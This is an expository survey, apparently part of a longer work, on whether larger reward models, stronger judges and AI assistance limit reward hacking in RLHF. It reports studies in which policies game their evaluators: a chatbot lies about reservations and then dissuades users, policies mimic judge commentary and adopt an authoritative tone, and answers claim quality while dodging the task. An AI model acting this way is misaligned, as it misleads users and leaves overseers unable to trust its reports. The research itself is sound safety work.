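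Repairs also had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into each round, up to three-quarters of the data. This hardly reduced the harm, though it improved the chatbots' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by warning a hesitant filmgoer that subtitles get tiring over several films. The filter often missed this because each message looks like harmless advice. The pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations with the hidden errors that came before them.

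Commercial developers have had some success in reducing sycophancy since they began to measure it. Anthropic reports a marked improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and says that its more capable recent models are better aligned still. If every gain in ability made models more inclined to please their raters, sycophancy should have increased instead. However, these results cover only the kinds of flattery that Anthropic knows how to test for, where correction is also most likely to work.

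## Whether larger reward models reduce the problem

Defenders of RLHF can reply that developers usually enlarge the reward model along with the policy. A larger reward model predicts raters' choices more accurately, which leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. If both models keep growing together, the evaluation gap might stay small or even shrink without people becoming better raters, however capable the policies become.

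Much of the support for this reply goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how hard developers can optimise a policy against reward models of different sizes before its outputs get worse.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold evaluator, and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold evaluator's scores.

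Gao and colleagues also measured how far optimisation had moved a policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one divides each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the outputs that the new policy produces. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. They worked with the square root of the divergence, which they called the distance d. If a policy used to choose evenly among 100 answers and now always gives the same one of them, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6, and d is about 2.1.

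The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For this method, the gain in gold score over the starting policy follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here α measures how fast optimisation improves results at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in earlier sections.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000 well.

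As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. To illustrate the effect of a lower β, we can use hypothetical values, keeping α at 1 and halving β from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Distance d | Gain when β = 0.2 | Gain when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.50 (peak) |
| 7.5 | −3.75 | 1.88 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 |

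The better reward model doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. The policy still gets worse after the peak, and by d = 10 it is no better than when it started.

Sometimes a postponement is all that developers need. With best-of-n sampling, reaching d = 2.5 takes about 1,400 answers to each prompt, but reaching d = 5 takes about 200 billion, so nobody would ever get past the second peak. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step builds on the one before, and without a penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The formula for reinforcement learning is

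R = d(α − β log d)

Here, lowering β delays the peak even more. With α at 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of about 2.7 to about 20. But as long as β is above zero, enough training will go past the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy will keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping. Random errors unrelated to quality need not cause a decline, as the earlier theorems about approval and error showed.

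Fresh ratings help because they train the reward model on what the policy now produces. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds, with a retrained reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. Gradual progress helps because it gives developers time for the extra rounds, but the returns diminish quickly.

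### Do larger policies exploit reward models more?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimized about as much as a smaller one, though it should have overoptimized more if the ability gap were the cause. They trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy gave better answers from the start, so it had less to gain. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the difference between its reward-model score and its gold score was also almost the same.

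The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. It seemed to make no particular difference whether the policy was larger than its reward model. This counts against the idea that RLHF works until the model becomes more capable than whatever scores it and then fails, though parameter count is only a rough guide to capability.

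Two policy sizes are weak evidence, and this result still rested on only those two when *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveyed the field. That survey also cites an experiment in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one when trained with methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. More recently, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three policies to answer medical questions, the larger two with 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini served as the judge, and a panel of three much stronger models provided a reference. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. But as training went on, the judge credited answers with meeting more and more rubric criteria that the panel said they hadn't met, and the share of such mistaken credits grew at a comparable rate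 for all three policies.

So a larger policy can be better overall and still exploit its judge about as much as a smaller one. That is mildly good news for defenders, since exploitation didn't speed up with size. But it didn't decrease either, even though the larger policy could do more of the task well without exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues warn against extending their formulas to much more capable models. They didn't think their policies were powerful enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and they expected the formulas might fail for policies that were. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while barely increasing d. A policy that understood its reward model, like the one Cotra imagines playing the training game, might make such a change. Developers who used d to decide when to stop would then get no warning.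 This could happen without a capability jump, if policies gradually became able to work out what the reward model gets wrong.

### How many ratings a reward model needs

A larger reward model helps little without enough ratings to train it. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons helped, but they found no simple formula for how much.

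Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They imagine that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, so M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as their number grows, roughly with the square root of its logarithm. Write K for the KL divergence that training allows, and p for the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true quality is then at most

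σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

While K is smaller than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving the policy further can improve it, and the ceiling on the gain grows in proportion to √K, which is Gao and colleagues' distance d. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and may make the policy worse. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows with the logarithm.

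Each doubling of K squares the number of comparisons needed. Suppose 10,000 comparisons support a certain K, and each new generation of models needs twice the K of the last. The next generation needs roughly 100 million comparisons, and the one after that needs 10 quadrillion. Human raters could fall behind at this rate even if AI progress were smooth.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each reward model achieved through best-of-n sampling. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these scores, and plain log M accounted for 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is much stronger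 than the evidence for the square root of log M specifically.

The independence assumption probably understates what a reward model can learn, because a model that learns why one answer is good can recognise others like it. The theory accounts for this only crudely, through p. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy, so the formula is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how many ratings a developer should buy.

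The experiments also included noisy labels, and the same trend appeared with a slightly looser fit. In the largest noisy dataset, about a third of the labels differed from the gold evaluator's real preferences. This result is reassuring about careless raters but not about consistently biased ones, because the errors were random and were most likely when two answers were about equally good.

### Judges larger than the policy

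Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a broader test with current methods in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write short stories, using judges that write out a verdict instead of reward models that output a number. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked the better one, and training moved the policy towards it. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion.

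Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator. It compared stories from different stages of training, and they converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten of every eleven comparisons.

Making the judge larger than the policy still helped. A 4-billion-parameter policy's Elo rating peaked at 1488 when it trained with a judge of its own size that gave only a verdict, at 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and at 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. By the Elo formula, the policy trained with the largest judge would beat the one trained with the equal-sized judge about 79% of the time. If a judge only had to match the policy, making it any larger should have made no difference.

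Size helped less reliably when the judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

A judge's accuracy was an even less reliable guide to the quality of the policy it would produce. When comparing human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than verdict-only judges of the same size. Yet training with verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, and across all eight, their policies peaked an average of 126 Elo points higher. Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning judge at several stages of its training. The version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than the later version that was 82.3% accurate.

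This matters for the defenders' reply because developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test. Like the advance tests of raters discussed earlier, a fixed test can miss mistakes the judge makes on the outputs that the policy learns to produce. Training against two judges with the same error rate on the test can therefore produce policies that behave quite differently.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy can mislead. A reward model might rank every pair of answers correctly but score them all between 0.500 and 0.501, which would give training almost no signal. Razin and colleagues prove that learning becomes very slow when a reward model barely separates the answers a policy is likely to give, and that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Their result concerns learning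 speed and doesn't transfer directly to judges that only pick a winner, so it probably doesn't explain what Raychev and colleagues saw. It does show that a reward model's quality isn't a single number that developers can raise by making the model larger.

Policy size also mattered more than in the 2022 experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but also the earliest, near step 130, and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked at about step 460, close to the end of the recorded run. In a separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

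Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't claim to have shown it. The result doesn't flatly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal distances from their starting points, because a step of training can move one policy further than another. The larger policy also didn't always decline early. With a verdict-only judge of the same 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450. The relative sizes of policy and judge therefore don't determine when the decline begins. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tries to separate the judge's own ability from its distance to the policy, which the next section discusses.

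Raychev and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The gold evaluator learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes only 79% of the time on stories it hadn't seen. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the main experiments covered only creative writing. The two kinds of judge differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold evaluator was itself a verdict-only model, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the verdict-only judges. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from both kinds of training, it preferred those from verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The advantage of verdict-only judges is therefore doubtful. The warning about accuracy is better supported because the two versions of the reasoning judge shared a format, though that comparison relied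 on the same gold evaluator.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for judges that don't reason. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with judges of up to 14 billion, and used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator. Larger judges generally delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak in the gold evaluator's scores. But most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their judge, and every policy was hacking severely by the end, even those with judges larger than themselves. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent the hacking. In the stories experiment, by contrast, policies with verdict-only judges lost only 60 Elo points on average between their peak and the end. But several peaked within about the last 40 recorded steps, so a later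 decline might not have had time to appear.

This pattern matches the 2022 curve. With a larger evaluator, results get better and training can run longer before the decline, and developers who stop in time can keep the improvement. But to know when to stop, they need a measure of quality that the policy hasn't learned to exploit, which the gold evaluator provided in these experiments.

### Fidelity to raters and fidelity to truth

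The reward model's errors and the raters' errors, which the robot hand helped to separate earlier, add up in the score. For any output,

reward-model score − true quality = (reward-model score − raters' approval) + (raters' approval − true quality)

Larger reward models and more ratings can reduce the error in predicting raters' choices. But training a reward model only to predict those choices does nothing to correct the raters' own errors, and a better model may reproduce those errors more accurately.

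Experiments with a gold evaluator measure only the gap between the reward model and that evaluator. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the robot hand as an example of what such experiments miss. If the hand's raters had been the gold standard, a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would have shown no decline in gold score, even though the policy still held the hand in front of the ball instead of grasping it.

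The stories experiment contains a milder case. When one policy's stories scored highest with the gold evaluator, 94% of them had the same opening line. A reader of the whole collection would notice this at once, but an evaluator that is shown two stories at a time can't penalize it, and neither can a smaller judge that copies that evaluator perfectly.

A reward model that predicts raters more accurately can even make the policy worse. In the earlier illustration, raters approve 50% of persuasive mistakes, and average approval is 0.70 for persuasion and 0.69 for truth-seeking. Suppose a small reward model underestimates how often raters approve persuasive mistakes and scores answers as if the rate were 40%. Persuasion then scores only 0.65, so training favours truth-seeking and the policy is right 70% of the time. A larger reward model that predicts the raters exactly favours persuasion, and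 accuracy falls to 50%.

A small reward model might also overestimate the raters' weakness for polish, in which case a larger one would help. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found overestimation to be more common than underestimation for at least one bias, the preference for longer answers. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as the ratings. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, but the models relied on length even more than the voters did. Early in training, a model predicted the vote correctly 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. More data and larger models reduced this excess. So part of what looks like human bias in a trained policy may come from a crude reward model, and scale can remove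 that part.

Scale also helped the models recognise quality that votes only partly reflect. With more data, models of all three sizes got better at spotting well-written answers that contained errors or missed the question. The largest model improved on all six tests with definite right answers, such as mathematics and code, and the smallest improved on none. This is the best evidence for the defenders' reply, because it suggests that a large model can learn something close to correctness from votes. But StackExchange voters often know the subject and have time to try an answer out, so a model that faithfully copied their judgments would already be useful.

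The models showed no such progress in predicting the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena. More training data didn't help, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the visitors' taste for long, heavily formatted answers conflicted with what the models had learned. When they adjusted for style, the largest model performed best. To predict the visitors' preferences more accurately, a reward model would have to learn their taste for length, which would not make it better at judging content.

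Shapira and colleagues find that even if a reward model had unlimited capacity and data, a consistent preference among raters for agreement would still pass into the reward. They also tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each question in which a user suggested a false answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions, and this share was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

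The three reward models differed in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. All three are also small by current standards. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so the reward models may have preferred an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. On most questions the corrections received higher rewards, and on those questions stronger selection by reward made the answers more truthful. But the bias didn't shrink when model size increased more than tenfold, which it should have done if it came mainly from small reward models failing to predict their raters.

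*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the paper on OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors described earlier, reports that larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded them for matching the supervisors' answers. This contradicts the simplest version of the objection, in which a more capable reward model always reproduces its raters' judgments more exactly.

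The gains were poorest on reward modelling, where the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the difference between its weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it could have reached with correct labels. When the supervisor was much weaker than the strong model, the strong model often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

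The researchers also tried reducing the gap between teacher and student by having a weak model teach a slightly stronger one, which taught a stronger one in turn. This helped considerably with chess puzzles but brought no improvement in preliminary tests on reward modelling. In those tests, small steps from one model to the next were not enough to keep the first supervisor's mistakes out of the last reward model.

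## Whether judge ability or the gap to the policy sets the pace

In the stories experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a judge that was already larger than the policy produced better results when it was larger still. This is awkward for anyone who expects trouble only once a policy overtakes its evaluator. It fits better with a simpler idea, here called the judge account, on which the pace and extent of exploitation depend on how good the judge is in absolute terms. On the rival gap account, they depend on how far the policy is ahead of the judge, or how little it is behind. (A later section describes a model of oversight built on the gap account, in which success depends on a difference in Elo ratings.)

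The two accounts make these predictions about exploitation.

| What changes | Judge account | Gap account |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge improve equally | Less | The same |
| Only the policy improves | The same | More |
| Only the judge improves | Less | Less |

An experiment that changes only the judge can't decide between them, because both predict the same result.

Which account is right matters most for human raters, who don't get much better from one generation of models to the next. A better policy should exploit them no more than its predecessor did if the judge account is right, but on the gap account the problem grows with every generation, whether progress is smooth or sudden. AI judges can improve along with the policy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post for Google DeepMind's alignment blog, expect developers to use each generation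 of models to judge the next, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. The gap would then be the difference between one generation and the next, so a capability jump would matter a great deal on the gap account and hardly at all on the judge account.

### A weakened judge

In the research paper behind that post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of roughly Gemini 2.5 Flash's class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't see the correct answers and wasn't updated during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

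When the policy was trained against only this judge, its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The policy learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add commentary that seemed to come from the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge was frozen. So a frozen judge doesn't necessarily examine every answer equally closely, and a policy can learn to write answers that get less scrutiny.

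Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. The policy exploited this judge sooner. The researchers describe exploitation as a problem that worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", which is the gap account. But weakening the judge both lowered its ability and widened the gap, so the result supports both accounts equally.

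Another of their findings may help explain why exploitation can come so quickly. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. For a policy rewarded by the judge, the difference in reward was much smaller. They suggest that mathematical skills are more specific than the judge's errors, which are similar across many kinds of questions, so a trick learned on a few problems may work on most others.

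### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

To separate the two accounts, Wang varied both the policy and the judge. Two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school word problems against eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 of the 16 possible pairings, in 42 training runs. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes".

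Wang measured exploitation by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, adjusted for where the judge started. If F₀ is the share before training and F the share later, then

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

For example, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later, which is about four-fifths of the way from 27% to 100%. The pace of exploitation is the number of training steps until this fraction reaches a threshold, usually one half. The depth is the fraction's average over steps 101 to 150.

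Wang measured the judge's ability as the probability that it scores a random correct answer from the policy above a random wrong one. A judge that guessed would get 50%. The judge's lead over the policy is this ability minus the policy's own accuracy, with both first converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success).

Two planned comparisons contradict the gap account.

| Comparison | Policy and judge (parameters) | Judge's lead | Steps to one half | Depth |
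|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 billion and 3 billion | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5 billion and 3 billion | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, as the policy and the judge got larger and the judge's lead shrank, exploitation came later and stayed shallower. The judge account predicts this result, while the gap account predicts earlier and deeper exploitation. The pace also differed widely between two pairings with fairly similar leads, 1.76 and 1.49. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 14 steps with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but only after about 45 with the 7-billion-parameter one.

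Across all 12 pairings, better judges tended to be exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between ability and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between lead and depth was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither ability nor lead correlated clearly with pace. Wang concludes that 12 pairings can't formally separate the accounts, even for depth. With only two policies, the lead is the judge's ability (in log-odds) minus one of two constants, so the two measures mostly move together. The study favours the judge account on depth, but its evidence on pace comes mainly from the two comparisons in the table, with two to four runs per pairing.

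A judge's ability also depends on more than its size. Within each model family, the larger judge held up better. But among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters facing the smaller policy, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

No pairing of policy and judge gained more than four percentage points of accuracy on new mathematics problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained about five points, but the smaller one made no clear gain. The smaller policy therefore had little to learn from this training except how to get its answers accepted. This makes the study a good test of how fast exploitation spreads, but it shows little about how exploitation competes with real improvement.

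### The same judge with a larger policy

The most direct test of the gap account keeps the judge fixed and enlarges the policy, and Wang's results on this test were mixed. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached 0.5 after about 90 steps and the smaller one after about 192, as the gap account predicts. But exploitation of this judge levelled off just below 0.5, so a slight difference between the policies could greatly change the number of steps each took to reach it. The two policies took about the same time to reach the lower threshold of 0.3. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach 0.3, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge there was no clear difference.

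Wang also ran a blind test of whether measurements made before training could predict the damage. Wang screened eight candidate measures on the first eight pairings and picked one that mostly reflected how widely the judge's scores were spread. Wang then locked the predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges. The chosen measure ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while judge ability ranked all three correctly. But a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six, so the test doesn't settle which measure is better.

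The main gap in the evidence concerns judges weaker than the policy, the case that most worries critics of RLHF. Wang tried only one judge smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter model paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The judge was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%, and it came from a different family of models. The policy exploited it about as soon and as deeply as it exploited the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but it had exploited that larger judge almost completely, which left little room for a weaker judge to do worse.

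Wang's measure of judge ability also depends partly on the policy. Each judge that faced both policies was worse at telling right from wrong on the larger policy's answers. The 3-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 84% to 81%, and that of a Llama judge of similar size fell from 76% to 70%. These drops are small compared with the differences between judges, but both policies were also small models. The earlier comparison by Zhou and colleagues covered a much wider range of abilities, and its judges missed far more of the strong models' mistakes.

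This undermines the judge account's prediction that improving only the policy changes nothing. A judge whose score on a fixed exam stays the same can still get worse at judging, because it now has to find mistakes in a better model's work. That comparison involved no training, though, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to exploit the difference.

### A model as its own judge

When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the policy have the same general capability. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (a different Zhou), trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on their own judgments, also using grade-school mathematics. Each model wrote several answers, judged them, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model went from accepting 72% of its own answers to accepting 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about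 20%.

Exploitation did not decrease with model size. After training, the original judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, 93% from the 8-billion one and 89% from the 14-billion one. This is evidence against the judge account, which predicts that exploitation will decrease as the policy and the judge both improve. It also rules out the idea that exploitation starts only when the policy becomes more capable than the judge.

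But size was a poor measure of how well these models could judge, because they used little of their problem-solving ability. Zhou had forced the policies to answer with little reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. As a judge, the 4-billion-parameter model could solve 93% of the problems without seeing the policy's answer. When it saw that answer first, it tended to agree. Even when told to solve the problem independently, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing the two cut this to 1.2%.

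So the same judge, with the same ability and the same gap, can be almost useless or very reliable depending on the procedure. There is a simple reason why writing an answer first works. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge makes the identical mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

For a judge that solves 93% of them, at most 7% of the wrong answers can pass.

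This limit depends on the judge's absolute ability, but it helps less as the problems get harder. A judge that solves only 40% of the problems could let through up to 60% of the wrong answers. It would also reject most of the right ones, since it accepts a correct answer only when it has found that answer itself. A policy that can solve more problems than its judge would then earn no reward for the extra ability. In a programming test without further training, Zhou found that writing a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse. *Hard2Verify* expresses the hope that judges need not be as powerful as the models they check. That would require judges to check an answer without solving the whole problem, but this procedure makes them solve it first.

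A judge does not have to be weaker than the policy to be fooled. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had played no part in training accepted 77% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, up from 57% before training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a more extreme case. An 8-billion-parameter policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, learned to write answers that avoided the task and claimed to be good. These answers also scored highly with the 120-billion-parameter gold evaluator and GPT-4.1. The small judge had learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning, so the two probably shared weaknesses, but GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the training.

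### Errors that the policy can reach

Both accounts compare overall abilities, but a policy needs only one error that the judge makes and that its own outputs sometimes trigger. Lyu and colleagues forecast which trick a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often it produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying again by 256, the number of answers in each training step, gives the expected number of rewarded tricks per step. A trick that appears in one answer in a hundred and that the judge accepts 80% of the time is rewarded about twice per step. In the main runs, no trick that started below 1.9 rewards per step took hold. Above that level, the time until a trick took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its starting rate.

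In ten further runs, with predictions recorded before training, the forecast was correct in nine. In four of the runs, the researchers blocked one trick with a fixed rule, as a developer might do after discovering it, and the forecast correctly predicted the next trick in three. In the other six, they planted only two tricks, chosen so that frequency and acceptance favored different ones, and the forecast was correct every time. In all nine correct cases, the trick also took hold within the predicted range of steps. With three judges not used to develop the method, the 1.9 level correctly predicted whether any trick would take hold in eight of nine runs.

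A judge's narrow weakness can matter more than its general skill if the policy happens to produce outputs that trigger it. One of the judges was a version of another with extra training as a checker. It was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in only one. This happened even though both judges had seen the correct answer, which the judges in the other studies had not.

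On this evidence, more capable policies may be riskier for a reason that neither account mentions, which is that a policy with more varied outputs will occasionally produce more kinds of answers that a judge wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, and variety can also reduce the risk, because spreading the policy's answers over more possibilities can make each trick rarer. A thousand tricks that each appear once in a million answers might all be too rare to affect training. Variety is more dangerous if the tricks are similar enough that rewarding one makes the others more likely, or if the training run is large enough for rare tricks to collect many rewards.

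The forecast comes from a single small policy with planted tricks, and it predicts only the first trick to take hold. In six runs a second trick took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A developer who blocks the first trick may therefore gain only a little time. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the trick that had originally taken hold, another took hold 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

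### From AI judges to human raters

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is the closest equivalent to a frozen judge. It stays fixed between rounds of human ratings while the policy tries tens of thousands of answers on it, as the policies did in these experiments. The findings about frozen judges therefore apply most directly to training between those rounds.

They apply less well to human raters. AI judges make some mistakes that no attentive person would, such as accepting a single brace as the answer to a mathematics problem. They can also be very credulous. In an experiment described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI judge believed the model arguing with it about 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, so people facing a much more capable AI may fail in quite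 different ways. The number of steps a policy took to fool a particular judge is almost no guide to how soon it would fool people.

Disagreement between raters gives some protection. A trick that works on three raters in ten earns approval 30% of the time, but it might work on a single credulous judge nearly every time. This helps only where raters have different weaknesses. Zhou assembled a panel of judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. After the policy had trained on its own verdicts, the panel still accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% accepted by the strictest member alone. When the panel supplied the reward, the figure reached 73%. People may well differ from one another more than these models do, but most of them like confident, fluent answers.

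Late in a shift, a tired human rater may stop checking the argument and go by length or tone, which biases the ratings in a direction that a policy can learn. On either account, a tired rater is a worse judge, even if the policy hasn't improved. Kenton and colleagues did something much like this when they cut their judge's assessment to fewer than 50 words.

The biggest difference between human raters and a frozen judge is that people can learn during the project. Once someone points out a trick, raters can look for it in the next batch, whereas a frozen judge goes on accepting it. Experiments with frozen judges therefore probably overstate how long a known trick would survive in RLHF. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something is added to prevent it. Raters who learn are not a fixed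 source, but they need to find out that an answer they approved was wrong, and another rater with the same blind spot can't tell them.

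## Whether AI assistance keeps evaluators level with the model

Defenders of RLHF object to comparing the policy with an unaided person, because an AI assistant may be able to point out errors that raters would miss. They argue that the relevant gap is between the policy and a rater with an assistant, and that assistants improve along with policies. A new model that writes subtler bugs should also be better at finding them, so a critic built from it could keep the evaluation gap small however capable the policy becomes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states the condition for this, which is that models get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at making them. Debates between more capable models should then lead to more accurate verdicts.

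### Critique, debate and recursive reward modelling

The simplest method is critique. The policy produces an output, a second model (the critic) lists possible faults, and the rater checks those faults before giving a verdict. This saves the rater most of the search. For example, the rater can run a program on the one input that the critic predicts will break it, rather than search the whole program for a bug.

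*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported faults that didn't exist. One of those experiments found that larger models are better critics, but also write outputs that are harder to criticise. The defenders' reply therefore depends on whether models' skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their outputs.

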